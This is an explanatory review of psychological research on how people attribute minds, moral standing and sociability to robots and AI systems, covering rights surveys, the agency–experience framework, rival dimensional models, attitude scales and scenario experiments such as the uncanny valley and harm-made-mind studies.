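# How people see robots and other artificial entities: the psychological evidence and its gaps

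## The questions, the terms and the scarcity of data found in 2021

Robots, chatbots and other machines now do things that people once saw only in living creatures, such as moving about on their own, answering questions and holding conversations. Most psychological research on how people respond to these machines concerns three judgments. People may see a mind in a machine and believe that it can think, plan or feel. They may believe that it matters morally, so that someone could wrong it. They may also treat it as a social partner to greet, trust or confide in. Sociability here means a machine's acceptance as such a partner.

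A person can make one of these judgments without the others. An owner of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999, may call it by name, play with it every evening, remark that it is in a bad mood, and still see nothing wrong in throwing it out when it breaks. In 2003 Batya Friedman and colleagues studied posts in online AIBO forums. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) reports that only 12% of the members affirmed that the robot had moral standing. That is a low figure for people who were presumably fond of the robot, since they had joined a forum about it. It is also a minimum, because the researchers relied on what members happened to write, and some may have believed the robot had moral standing without saying so.

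Some statistical evidence supports treating judgments of mind, moral standing and sociability as separate. Damholdt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 339 people about social robots and looked for sets of questions whose answers rose and fell together. They ended with 25 questions in three sets, according to a summary by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. *Attitudes towards social robots ASOR* (Dobrosovestnova, 2024) describes the sets as covering the robot's emotional and mental life, its reliability and good intentions towards the person, and its status and role as a social agent. These sets match the three judgments only roughly. Social obligations towards the robot, for instance, fall in the same set as its mental life. People therefore seem to make several distinct judgments about robots, though the boundaries between them depend partly on which questions a researcher asks.

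### Basic terms

An *artificial entity* is any robot, chatbot, AI system, simulation or other machine or program made by people or other machines. Harris and Anthis (2021) chose the term for its breadth in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*. The word "robot" suggests a humanlike body to many people, but a program that could suffer might have no body.

*Sentience* is the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. It differs from intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player without anyone thinking it enjoys winning.

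*Mind perception* is a person's judgment that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Researchers usually divide these capacities into *agency*, the capacity to plan, think and control oneself, and *experience*, the capacity to feel, such as pain, fear or joy. Akechi and colleagues (2018) asked 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic participants to rate various entities. Both groups rated robots as having more agency than dogs or human infants, but about as little experience as rocks. According to the Sentience Institute's summary, participants blamed entities more for wrongdoing when they saw more agency in them, and gave them more moral consideration when they saw more experience.

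In philosophy, a *moral agent* is a being that can do wrong and bear responsibility for it, and a *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient.

*Moral standing* is the status of mattering morally for one's own sake. *Moral consideration* is the weight that people actually give to an entity's interests or treatment, for whatever reason. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about a right for robots and AI programs to be protected from cruel treatment. Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, had proposed such protection for the sake of humans, drawing on Kant's argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. Someone who accepts the protection on that ground gives robots moral consideration without granting them moral standing,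 but gives the same survey answer as someone who thinks that robots can be victims.

Legal rights are another separate matter, because they need not rest on a belief that the holder feels anything. Corporations, for example, can own property and sue, and New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person.

Two more terms come from psychology. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. It is broader than mind perception, since it includes seeing a face in the front of a car. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes the *moral circle* as an imagined boundary between the beings a person considers worthy of moral consideration and those they do not.

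### What people believe and what machines are

Studies of mind perception measure what people believe about the minds of others. When participants rate a robot's capacity for pain as low as a rock's, the researcher learns nothing about whether the robot can feel pain. People can be wrong in either direction. They may believe that a whimpering toy is in pain, or they might fail to recognize that a program can suffer because it shows no outward sign of it.

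Brian Duffy, a researcher in human-robot interaction, argued in 2006 that in social dealings with a machine, whether it appears to have intentions or consciousness matters more than whether it has them. A psychologist who wants to predict whether people will comfort a robot, or vote for a law to protect it, needs to know how the robot seems to them.

Philosophers disagree about whether people's beliefs about machines should also settle how people *ought* to treat them. John-Stewart Gordon (2020) holds that the moral status of intelligent robots depends on facts about the robots, above all whether they can reason and decide morally, and not on popular opinion. Cindy Friedman (2019) takes nearly the opposite view, that what matters is whether people view robots as conscious. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have developed a broader "social-relational" approach, which bases moral consideration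 on people's relations with an entity rather than on proof of its inner properties. On their view, evidence about how people see and treat robots bears directly on what people owe robots, while on Gordon's it bears only on how people are likely to behave. But even the social-relational approach gives no reason to treat a survey as evidence that a machine has feelings, although it makes that question less important for ethics.

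### The 2021 literature review

By 2020 scholars in several fields had written about the moral consideration of artificial entities, often without knowing of one another's work. Earlier reviewers had chosen their sources by judgment, but Harris and Anthis searched systematically. Both worked at the Sentience Institute, which favours widening the moral circle to include, among others, possible sentient machines, so they had a reason to find the subject important and under-studied. But they published their search terms, a summary of every item and their scoring so that others could check the result.

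Harris and Anthis searched four academic databases (Scopus, Web of Science, ScienceDirect and the ACM Digital Library) and Google Scholar in August and September 2020. Some search phrases concerned rights, such as "robot rights", while others paired moral terms, such as "moral circle", with words for machines. A smaller group concerned suffering, such as "suffering subroutines", meaning parts of a program that might feel pain. The searches produced 2,692 results to screen, including duplicates. Harris and Anthis read titles and abstracts for the database results and stopped at the first 200 results for Google Scholar. They excluded work that only briefly touched on the subject, work that asked whether machines can do wrong but not whether they can be wronged, and non-academic formats such as blog posts and newspaper opinion pieces. That left 294 items.

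Philosophers or ethicists led 82 of these items, lawyers 49, psychologists 20, political scientists three and business scholars three. Economics and sociology had no separate categories and were presumably included in the 18 items under "other social sciences". A lead author's discipline is only a rough guide to whether a paper contains data. Psychologists also write theory, and Gabriel Lima, who led one of the opinion surveys, worked in a school of computing. But Harris and Anthis also concluded from the papers' contents that there was little data, and that most of it came from a few psychological studies of attitudes.

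Some of that data was very limited. In an experiment by Lynne Hall (2005), eight people could hurt an animated character that reacted as if in pain. The review's main text lists the experiment as evidence that people grant machines more consideration when alone than in a group. The appendix reports the opposite, that participants seemed less willing to hurt the character in a group. Eight participants are too few to give either version much support.

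### Why agreement ran from 9.4% to 70%

Only five papers had asked people whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. Agreement with favourable statements ranged from 9.4% to 70%, and Harris and Anthis concluded that general trends were difficult to extract.

The 9.4% comes from a 2008 survey of 500 people in Japan, which Makoto Nakada reported in 2011. Respondents were asked whether robots should in future have rights similar to those of fetuses or of coma patients without awareness. People might reject this odd comparison because robots seem to have no claim to anything, because it seems insulting to patients, or because of their views on abortion. Nakada also offered a gentler statement, that robots might become a subject of "affection or consideration" as the earth, mountains and rivers are, and 21.4% agreed. When he repeated the survey with 431 people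 in 2010, 13.5% agreed with the first statement and 29.6% with the second. In both years, the gentler statement drew more than twice as much agreement.

The 70% comes from James Hughes's 2005 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members favour using technology to extend human abilities. They supported human rights for robots "who think and feel like human beings" and pose no threat to people. These conditions removed two of the most likely objections, that a machine could never feel and that it might be dangerous, and Hughes asked some of the people most inclined to agree.

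The two surveys differ in country, year, type of respondent, wording and whether the robot in question could feel. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap of 60 percentage points, but the figures are not enough to work out how much each contributed. Averaging the two results would give about 40%, which would describe neither group.

Nakada's later paper, *Robots and Privacy in Japanese, Thai and Chinese Cultures* (2012), suggests that views on robot rights may differ by nationality. Given the same statements, Chinese respondents seemed the most favourable to robot rights, followed by Thai respondents. But the three countries' surveys took place in different years, and the paper's main subject was intercultural ethics and privacy.

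Lima and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on wording because they varied it at random within one sample. They asked 1,270 US users of an online work platform about 11 possible rights for future robots and AI programs. For example, some participants read that robots "should receive payment for their work", and others that robots should have *the right* to be paid. Support for certain rights was higher when the statement made the machine the object of someone else's action, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs". On average, participants opposed every right except protection from cruelty.

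Those opinions were also fairly easy to shift. Participants who spent about a minute and a half reading cards about companies, rivers and other non-human holders of rights changed their average answer by 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale. The ten unpopular rights remained unpopular on average. Still, if answers move this much after a short read, a percentage from one survey is weak evidence of a settled public view. Larger and repeated surveys have since replaced these early figures.

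### The gap and the limits of the search

Harris and Anthis called for psychological, sociological, economic and organisational research on how artificial entities will become part of society, and on what will determine whether people take those entities' interests into account. Their concrete proposals were narrower, dealing with opinions and the messages that might shape them. They suggested surveys and focus groups on a wider range of influences on attitudes, experiments on persuasive messages, and analysis of news articles, opinion pieces and science fiction. They also wanted to know how attitudes to machines relate to the way people treat animals and human outsiders. They gave no example of an economic or organisational study, and researchers have since done far more on attitudes than on institutions.

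Pauketat, also of the Sentience Institute, described a related shortage of psychological research in the same month. Psychologists had begun to study how people regard existing robots but had done very little work on future machines that might be sentient. Nobody knew, for example, whether people would care as much about a program they never see as about a robot in their home, or whether concern for machines would compete with concern for animals.

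The apparent scarcity of data depends partly on what the search could find. Harris and Anthis acknowledged that they had looked for explicit talk of rights, morality or suffering and had probably missed work that used other terms. They missed "Robots Should Be Slaves", for example, a well-known article in which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues against moral consideration for current robots. Other scholars had never written on the subject because they thought it absurd. The futurist Sohail Inayatullah recalled colleagues in Pakistan mocking him for worrying about robot rights in a country that lacked human rights. The absence of such sceptics affects one of the review's main results, an average score of 3.8 across 192 items whose positions were rated from 1 (strongly against moral consideration) to 5 (strongly in favour). Computer scientists and computer engineers who did write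 on the subject averaged 2.6.

The search also missed experiments. The review's references omit the AIBO forum study and later studies by the same group, including work by Peter Kahn and Gail Melson on whether people attribute moral standing to robots. Harris filled in some of this history a year later. Researchers in the much larger field of human-robot interaction seldom framed their work in moral terms. Pauketat lists studies of people trusting a guide robot until it made a mistake, young adults kicking unsupervised street-cleaning robots, and children learning a second language from a robot at school. Data on how people behave around robots was therefore less scarce in 2021 than a count of 294 mostly theoretical items suggests. The shortage was of studies connecting that behaviour to moral consideration, to machines that might be sentient, and to the institutions that would have to deal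 with them.

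## Questionnaires that measure how much mind people see in a machine

Psychologists usually measure mind perception by describing an entity to people and asking them how much of each listed mental capacity it has. An article in *Science* introduced the division of these capacities into agency and experience, which has shaped much of the later research on how people see robots.

### The Mind Survey of 2007

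*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used an online survey about 13 characters to test whether people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more, as researchers had generally assumed. Seven characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot head with a movable face that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to interact with people.

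Visitors read a short description of each of the 13 characters and then chose a survey. Eighteen of the surveys each dealt with one mental capacity, such as pain, memory or planning. Each of these presented all 78 possible pairs of characters, and for each pair the respondent judged which character had more of the capacity, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Six other surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. People completed 2,399 surveys, or about 100 for each of the 24 questions.

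This method yields only a ranking, so if Kismet comes below the dog for pain, we can't tell whether respondents thought Kismet could feel a little pain or none.

### How 18 capacities became two dimensions

Gray and colleagues first averaged the answers to give each character one score for each capacity, then calculated the correlations between capacities across the characters. A correlation, written *r*, is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 when they have no linear relation. If the characters with high scores for hunger also have high scores for fear, the correlation will be close to 1, and one score can replace both with little loss of information. Factor analysis is a family of methods for simplifying many measures at once in this way. Gray and colleagues used a version called principal component analysis.

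The analyst first rescales each capacity's scores to have a variance, or spread, of 1, so the 18 capacities have a total variance of 18. The first component is the weighted combination of capacities that accounts for as much of this total as possible, and its *eigenvalue* is the amount it accounts for. In the Mind Survey, the first eigenvalue was 15.85, or 88% of the total. The second component accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variance, and its eigenvalue was 1.46, or 8% of the total. Gray and colleagues kept two components because no others had an eigenvalue above 1, which means that none of the others accounted for more variance than a single capacity has.

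At this stage the first component is close to a general "amount of mind", because nearly all the capacities rise together. Gray and colleagues therefore rotated the axes to line them up with clusters of capacities, which doesn't change the characters' positions relative to one another. One axis then correlated most strongly with hunger (0.97), fear (0.93) and pain (0.89), and they named it experience. The other, which they named agency, correlated most strongly with self-control (0.97), morality (0.93) and memory (0.91).

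After rotation, experience and agency each explain about 48% of the variance, calculated by squaring and adding the correlations in the article's supplement. The article attributes 88% to experience and 8% to agency, which makes experience look eleven times as important, but those percentages belong to the components before rotation.

Some capacities do not belong clearly to either dimension. Consciousness correlated 0.71 with experience and 0.69 with agency. This is awkward for research on machines, because people often most want to know whether a machine is conscious, and a score for experience depends much more on hunger and fear than on consciousness.

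*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in an earlier survey rated the robot Kismet between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl in agency, and about level with a dead woman in experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues later ran a similar survey about 14 AI systems.

The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. Respondents thought it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (*r* = 0.85, against 0.26 for agency), and that characters with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (*r* = 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Gray and colleagues connected this pattern with the old distinction between moral patients and moral agents, and many later studies of robots build on that connection.

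Each of these correlations is calculated from 13 points, one per character, and only one of the characters was a robot. Even if the characters were a random sample of everything that might have a mind, a correlation of 0.85 from 13 cases would be compatible with a true value from about 0.56 to 0.95, and one of 0.26 with a true value from −0.34 to 0.71. The correlations show that people feel worse about harming a child than a frog, and also credit the child with more feeling. But because most respondents answered only one survey, they never gave both judgments, so the correlations cannot show that a person who sees more feeling in a robot will be more reluctant to harm it.

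### Why other studies find one dimension or three

If one group of people ranks characters for joy and another ranks them for pain, the two rankings can agree without anyone thinking of joy and pain as belonging together. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) raised this objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, and instead had each participant rate only one or two characters on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. The second repeated the first with 406 people, the third showed 400 people the beetle and the robot side by side, and the fourth spread 431 people over 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

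All four studies produced three dimensions, which Weisman and colleagues named body (such as hunger and pain), heart (such as pride, guilt and telling right from wrong) and mind (such as seeing, remembering and working toward a goal). Each combines capacities that Gray's team had separated into experience and agency. Seeing is a kind of experience, for example, but it was grouped with memory and goals. Participants readily agreed that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, but largely denied that it had free will or could tell right from wrong. Describing robots as having middling agency and little experience hides both results.

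The disagreement arose mainly from whether the analysis compared characters or people, not from the longer list of capacities. When Weisman's team put all 40 capacities through Gray's paired comparisons, with 549 new participants, they again got two dimensions, roughly agency and experience. In the beetle and robot studies, averaging the answers for each character would have left only two sets of scores, which can differ along only one dimension. Any further dimensions had to come from differences among people rating the same character. For example, someone who thinks a robot can feel pride tends to think it can feel guilt too, whether or not they think it can see.

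*A question of perspective* (Bögemann, Harris and Nestler, 2025) analysed the same ratings in two ways, using samples of 157 and 150 people. Differences between the things rated gave two dimensions resembling agency and experience, while differences between the raters gave three resembling body, heart and mind. This is the best available explanation of why some studies find two dimensions and others three, though it does not settle every case. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) had 48 people play a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer, and found two dimensions in the players' individual ratings. However, it used Gray's 18 capacities, which do not include seeing or hearing, so a dimension built around perception could hardly have appeared.

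Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions but grouped mental capacities differently. Affect covers both bodily needs and emotions. Moral and mental regulation covers values, planning and understanding other minds. Reality interaction covers perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. The two sets overlap a good deal, and Malle matched them one to one. Malle objected mainly to the labels Weisman's team had used, since much of what they had put under "heart" concerns morality and self-control.

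His studies also show that the number of dimensions found depends heavily on the rule for deciding how many components to keep. Counting every component with an eigenvalue above 1 tends to give too many when the list of capacities is long, because even unrelated answers correlate slightly by chance. Parallel analysis instead shuffles the data hundreds of times to find out how large chance components are, and keeps only the components that are larger. When Malle asked 100 people which of 60 capacities they would *want* in a home robot, two older rules gave between six and 13 dimensions, and parallel analysis gave three or four. The count also depends on the researcher's judgment about what is interpretable. In another study of wanted capacities, parallel analysis again gave three dimensions, but Malle could not make sense of them and chose five, which separated pleasant from unpleasant feelings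 and moral from social understanding.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue for a single dimension in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*. In their four studies, every participant rated every entity on every capacity, and one component accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance. This is similar to the 2007 result, in which the first component accounted for 88%. The two teams disagree about whether the small remaining variance should count as a second dimension.

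The number of capacities affects that decision. Tzelios and colleagues asked about 40 or more entities, so they used only six to nine capacities to keep the task bearable. With six capacities, a second component must account for about 17% of the variance to have an eigenvalue above 1. With 18, it needs less than 6%. The second component in the 2007 data accounted for 8%, which is enough with 18 capacities but would not be with six. Tzelios's team also used nine other rules, most of which pointed to one dimension in every study. One of these, the "broken stick" rule, compares each component with the share it would get if the variance were broken into pieces at random. With 18 capacities, the second component would need about 14%, so this rule would also have reduced the 2007 data to one dimension.

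The number of dimensions a study finds also depends on which characters it includes. A list made up only of cases like an adult human, who has nearly every capacity, and a rock, which has none, would always produce one dimension. A second appears when the list includes things that people think can plan but not feel, such as God, or feel but not plan, such as babies. The choice of characters cannot fully explain the single-dimension results, however, because those studies included God, Google and Apple's voice assistant Siri.

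Tzelios's team averaged over participants before counting dimensions, even though their design did not require it. Averaging makes the first component look stronger because it cancels out disagreement between people. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 people in Japan about Gray's 18 capacities in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*. They apparently did not average over participants, and the first component accounted for only 63% of the variance and the second for 12%.

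| Study | What most participants rated | Averaged over people first? | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 characters on one capacity | Yes | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues | One or two characters on 40 capacities | No | 3 |
| Malle | One agent on 28 to 60 capacities | No | 3, or 5 for capacities wanted in a robot |
| Tzelios and colleagues | 40 or 43 entities on six to nine capacities | Yes | 1 |

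Agency and experience are reasonable dimensions for comparing a chatbot with a dog or a car, but they are less useful for describing how one person's beliefs about a chatbot relate to each other. Researchers can also report each capacity separately. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes how recent work on chatbots often starts from the same long lists of capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

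### Fourteen AI systems on the same scale as rocks and people

People now meet more kinds of machines than one robot can represent. Ladak and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Sentience Institute, asked 975 US residents about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. The sample matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency (making plans and self-control) and two measured experience (pain and pleasure). The other four concerned moral agency and what the study calls moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

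| Measure | Lowest entity | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9 | Roomba, 23 | Tesla self-driving car, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 12 | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

Jennie is a robot puppy for people who want company, Roomba is a vacuum cleaner, and Cicero is a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Participants rated every AI system below an ant in both experience and moral patiency. ChatGPT's score for experience did not differ reliably from a rock's. The systems varied more in agency. Jennie ranked last among them in agency but first in experience, a difference that a single scale of "how much mind" would have hidden.

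The car's score for moral agency was similar to a chimpanzee's, though well below a corporation's. Ladak and colleagues worry that people may blame such a machine for harm when its makers should be held responsible. That is possible, but one of the two questions was how morally wrong it would be "for this entity to harm a person". A participant could give a high rating because a car crash is terrible, without thinking the car had done wrong.

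The short descriptions probably also affected the scores. Participants rated ants higher in agency than chickens. The text about ants mentioned working together to build nests and defend the colony, while the text about chickens began with laying eggs. Many participants presumably knew Cicero only from its two sentences, which described it as negotiating and using "deceptive strategies" against the best human players. Its higher agency rating may reflect that text as much as any settled opinion.

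With 14 AI systems and many ratings of each, the study could also test whether the moral pattern from 2007 held among machines, and it held in part. Experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as agency did. But agency and experience predicted moral agency about equally, so the pairing of agency with blame was weaker than among Gray's 13 characters. These results are still associations between answers that the same person gave on the same page. Scenario experiments, which change a machine's apparent mind and then measure any change in moral judgment, are a better test of cause.

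More recent ratings also put agency above experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. They then talked for 15 minutes with a companion on Replika, an app for conversation and friendship, and rated that companion at 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. The sample was small, and half of the participants had just read that the companion had no mind or emotion. Still, the typical participant did not believe after the conversation that the companion could feel.

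These agency scores seem higher than those Ladak's team found, since 4.24 is just above the middle of its scale and even Cicero's 39 is below the middle. The two studies covered different machines, but they also defined agency differently. Banks and Li included remembering and communicating, which are easy to attribute to a computer, while Ladak's team asked only about planning and self-control. A machine's agency score can therefore depend on the questions used to measure it.

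### Scales that measure attitudes to robots

A person can think that robots have no feelings and still dislike having one in the room. Researchers in human-robot interaction measure such reactions with their own questionnaires, three of which are especially common.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale in Japan in 2006. It has 14 statements in three groups, on interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and emotions in interactions with robots. One statement is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." A person who agrees is worried about a possible robot, and may or may not think that any robot has emotions now.

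The Godspeed questionnaire, by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2009), asks people to rate a particular robot they have just met by placing it between pairs of opposite words. It gives five scores: anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive the robot seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The anthropomorphism score includes the pair "unconscious" and "conscious", along with pairs about how natural the robot looks and how smoothly it moves. A robot that moves gracefully could therefore score well on anthropomorphism even among people who are certain that it is not conscious.

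Colleen Carpinella and colleagues developed the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, in 2017, partly to improve on Godspeed. People judge how closely 18 words fit a robot, and their answers give scores for warmth, competence and discomfort. Warmth and competence are also the main dimensions on which people judge strangers and social groups. They resemble experience and agency but are not the same. A robot can seem warm because its voice is friendly, and a calculator is competent without having any plans.

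### What a rating means

People can give a robot the same score on a questionnaire for different reasons. Someone who rates its capacity to remember at 5 out of 7 may believe that it has memories as people do. They may instead be speaking loosely, like a driver who says that the car refuses to start, or guessing that the robot has a hard drive.

The difference is perhaps harmless for memory, since a computer stores information whether or not it has a mind, but it matters much more for feelings. A participant might give the puppy Jennie a few points for pain because they assume a sensor makes it whimper when someone squeezes it too hard. Weisman's participants may have credited robots with sensing temperatures simply because they thought the robots were likely to contain thermometers. Questionnaires often use figurative language themselves. The Mind Survey, for example, described Kismet as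 a robot that "delivers his own signals back to the human partner".

Questionnaires can also understate people's impressions of a machine. Takahashi and colleagues argue that a person can meet a humanlike android, have a strong impression that it is hungry, and still give it the lowest score for hunger because they know that machines do not eat. To get closer to impressions, the researchers also had their 500 participants rate seven targets on 21 scales between paired adjectives, such as cold and warm or mechanical and humanlike. The two main dimensions of these ratings, emotion and intelligence, correlated with experience and agency from Gray's questions at 0.80 and 0.75 respectively. Takahashi's team concluded that the adjectives can replace questions about capacities. But the targets included a baby, a tree and a god, and people would rate a baby as more emotional than a tree on any sensible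 questionnaire. The overall correlation therefore does not establish that impressions and stated beliefs match for robots, the case that prompted the study.

Another check is to ask people directly whether a robot has a mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) compared the answers with ratings of separate capacities. Across six studies with 967 people in total, it found a moderate link between rating a humanoid robot as capable of feeling and saying that the robot had a mind. A moderate link means that many people grant a robot some feeling but deny it a mind, or the reverse. Some of them may have been using the ratings figuratively, and others may mean something more demanding by "a mind".

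Indirect measures infer a belief from what people predict or do, and their results often differ from what people say. One of them adapts the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child predicts where Sally will look for it when she returns. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally has a false belief. An adult who makes the same prediction about a robot seems to credit the robot with a belief. But in earlier research that Banks and Li summarise, most such measures did not match people's explicit statements about whether a robot had a mind. In other research they cite, treating machines socially was linked to automatic, unspoken ways of humanising them, but not to saying that they are humanlike.

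Some adults who predict that the robot will search the basket may secretly believe that it has a mind and be too embarrassed to say so. Others may predict the same thing because nothing has updated the robot's stored record of where the marble is, which is another guess about design. To find out which they mean, a researcher would have to ask further questions, such as what happens inside the robot when someone hits it and whether the robot feels anything.

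## Scenario experiments on what makes people see a mind in a machine

In a *scenario experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to different descriptions, pictures or videos of a machine, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers is good evidence that the versions caused it. Researchers can use this method to find out why people see more feeling in one robot than in another. Questionnaire ratings alone don't show this, because two robots usually differ in many ways.

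### Three reasons to see human qualities in a machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise and when they don't. It has three parts:

- **Knowledge about humans.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they use this knowledge to interpret other things. They do so most readily when something about the thing, such as a face or a voice, brings humans to mind.
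- **The need to predict.** Waytz, in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, describes this as a desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings through control, predictability and understanding. Someone whose printer jams at random may start to think of it as stubborn, which at least gives them an idea of what it will do next.
- **The need for company.** People who lack contact with other people should be more inclined to find human qualities in a pet or a gadget.

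Scenario experiments are best suited to testing how a machine's features affect whether people see a mind in it. A researcher can easily change a robot's face, but a paragraph of text is unlikely to make a participant lonely. Most of these experiments therefore vary the machine and provide less evidence about how people's own needs affect what they see in it.

### Humanlike faces and apparent feelings

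*Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) tested how a robot's face affects people who meet the robot in person. A wheeled robot helped 30 university students and staff take their blood pressure three times. Its screen showed a humanlike face, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot". Each participant saw all three screens, in random order.

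Participants rated how alive the robot seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 20 with no face, 31 with the silver face and 41 with the humanlike one. They also credited the robot with more agency and experience when it had either face than when it had none. The robot did the same job each time, so the display probably caused the difference. But the participants knew the study was about which robot people preferred, and some may have exaggerated the contrast because they thought the researchers expected one.

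A humanlike appearance can also disturb people. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, up to a point, after which the robots become unsettling. He called this dip the "uncanny valley". Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, attributed the unease to mind perception, arguing that people expect machines to do things but not to feel things, and that a humanlike face suggests a machine can feel.

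In one experiment, 120 people watched a 12-second video of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. Some saw its face, while others saw it only from behind, with its wiring exposed. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was low in both groups, but higher for the face (1.77) than for the wiring (1.32). Ratings of Kaspar's capacity for pain and fear differed in the same way (1.71 against 1.30), but ratings of its agency did not clearly differ. Viewers who rated its capacity to feel more highly were also more uneasy. The effect could run in either direction, since being unsettled by a robot may make people readier to believe that it feels.

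The second experiment is stronger evidence because Gray and Wegner directly varied whether the machine seemed able to feel, and left out the face. They gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer. It was either just powerful, able to plan and control itself, or able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the planning one and 3.27 for the feeling one. Only about 15 people read each version, but a gap of almost two points on a five-point scale is much too large to be due to chance. Worry about what a hungry computer would do probably doesn't explain the gap, because a computer that acts independently sounds at least as dangerous and hardly troubled readers.

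In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man. He unsettled them more when he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when he could not plan (1.98) or was normal (1.88). People seem to be uneasy when something's feelings differ from those they think it should have, so feeling is not unsettling in itself.

This does not show that humanlike faces disturb people because people see experience in them. Participants in Broadbent's study rated the silver face eerier than the humanlike one (54 against 40 out of 100) but saw no more experience in it. Among people looking at the same face, eeriness was not clearly related to perceived experience, though 30 people are too few to rule out a weak link. Participants who found the humanlike face eerier saw the robot as less sociable, amiable and trustworthy. Broadbent and colleagues also objected that the front and back of Kaspar differ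 in more than how humanlike they look. Gray and Wegner themselves accepted that the uncanny valley probably has several causes, and noted that monkeys also show it.

### Harm to a robot

People may also see more mind in a machine because of what someone does to it. This cause does not fit neatly into the three-part theory. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand moral acts through a template with two roles, an agent who intends the act and a patient who suffers from it. If someone reads about an act of cruelty whose only possible victim is a robot, the template leads them to see the robot as able to suffer.

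Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) tested this idea in *The Harm-Made Mind*, using victims that people usually see as having little or no mind. In four experiments, people attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse after reading that someone had harmed it on purpose. In one story, a nurse deliberately unplugged a patient's food supply (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*).

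A fifth experiment, with a fully conscious victim, had the opposite result. According to Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*, people who read that a boss had physically abused a woman called Sharon thought she was less aware and less able to feel pain than did people who read a version without abuse. Psychologists call this dehumanisation, and one explanation is that denying a victim's mind makes the harm easier to accept.

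In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and 677 participants. In the original story, a Dr Richardson either stabs a scalpel into the sensors of a robot called George or, in the harmless version, re-oils its circuits. George also has "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing fear. Wieringa's team suspected that this detail had made the effect larger, so they also wrote harmful and harmless versions in which George lacks these abilities, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the four versions.

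The second replication also fixed a flaw in the plot. In the original story, Dr Richardson attacks the robot, George, because he envies its creator, so a reader could take the creator to be the real victim. In the replication, Richardson is the creator, and he knowingly harms the robot because he is bored with maintaining it.

| Replication and type of robot | Pain: harmed | Pain: not harmed | Overall mind: harmed | Overall mind: not harmed |
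|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simulates emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| First, no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second, simulates emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Second, no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

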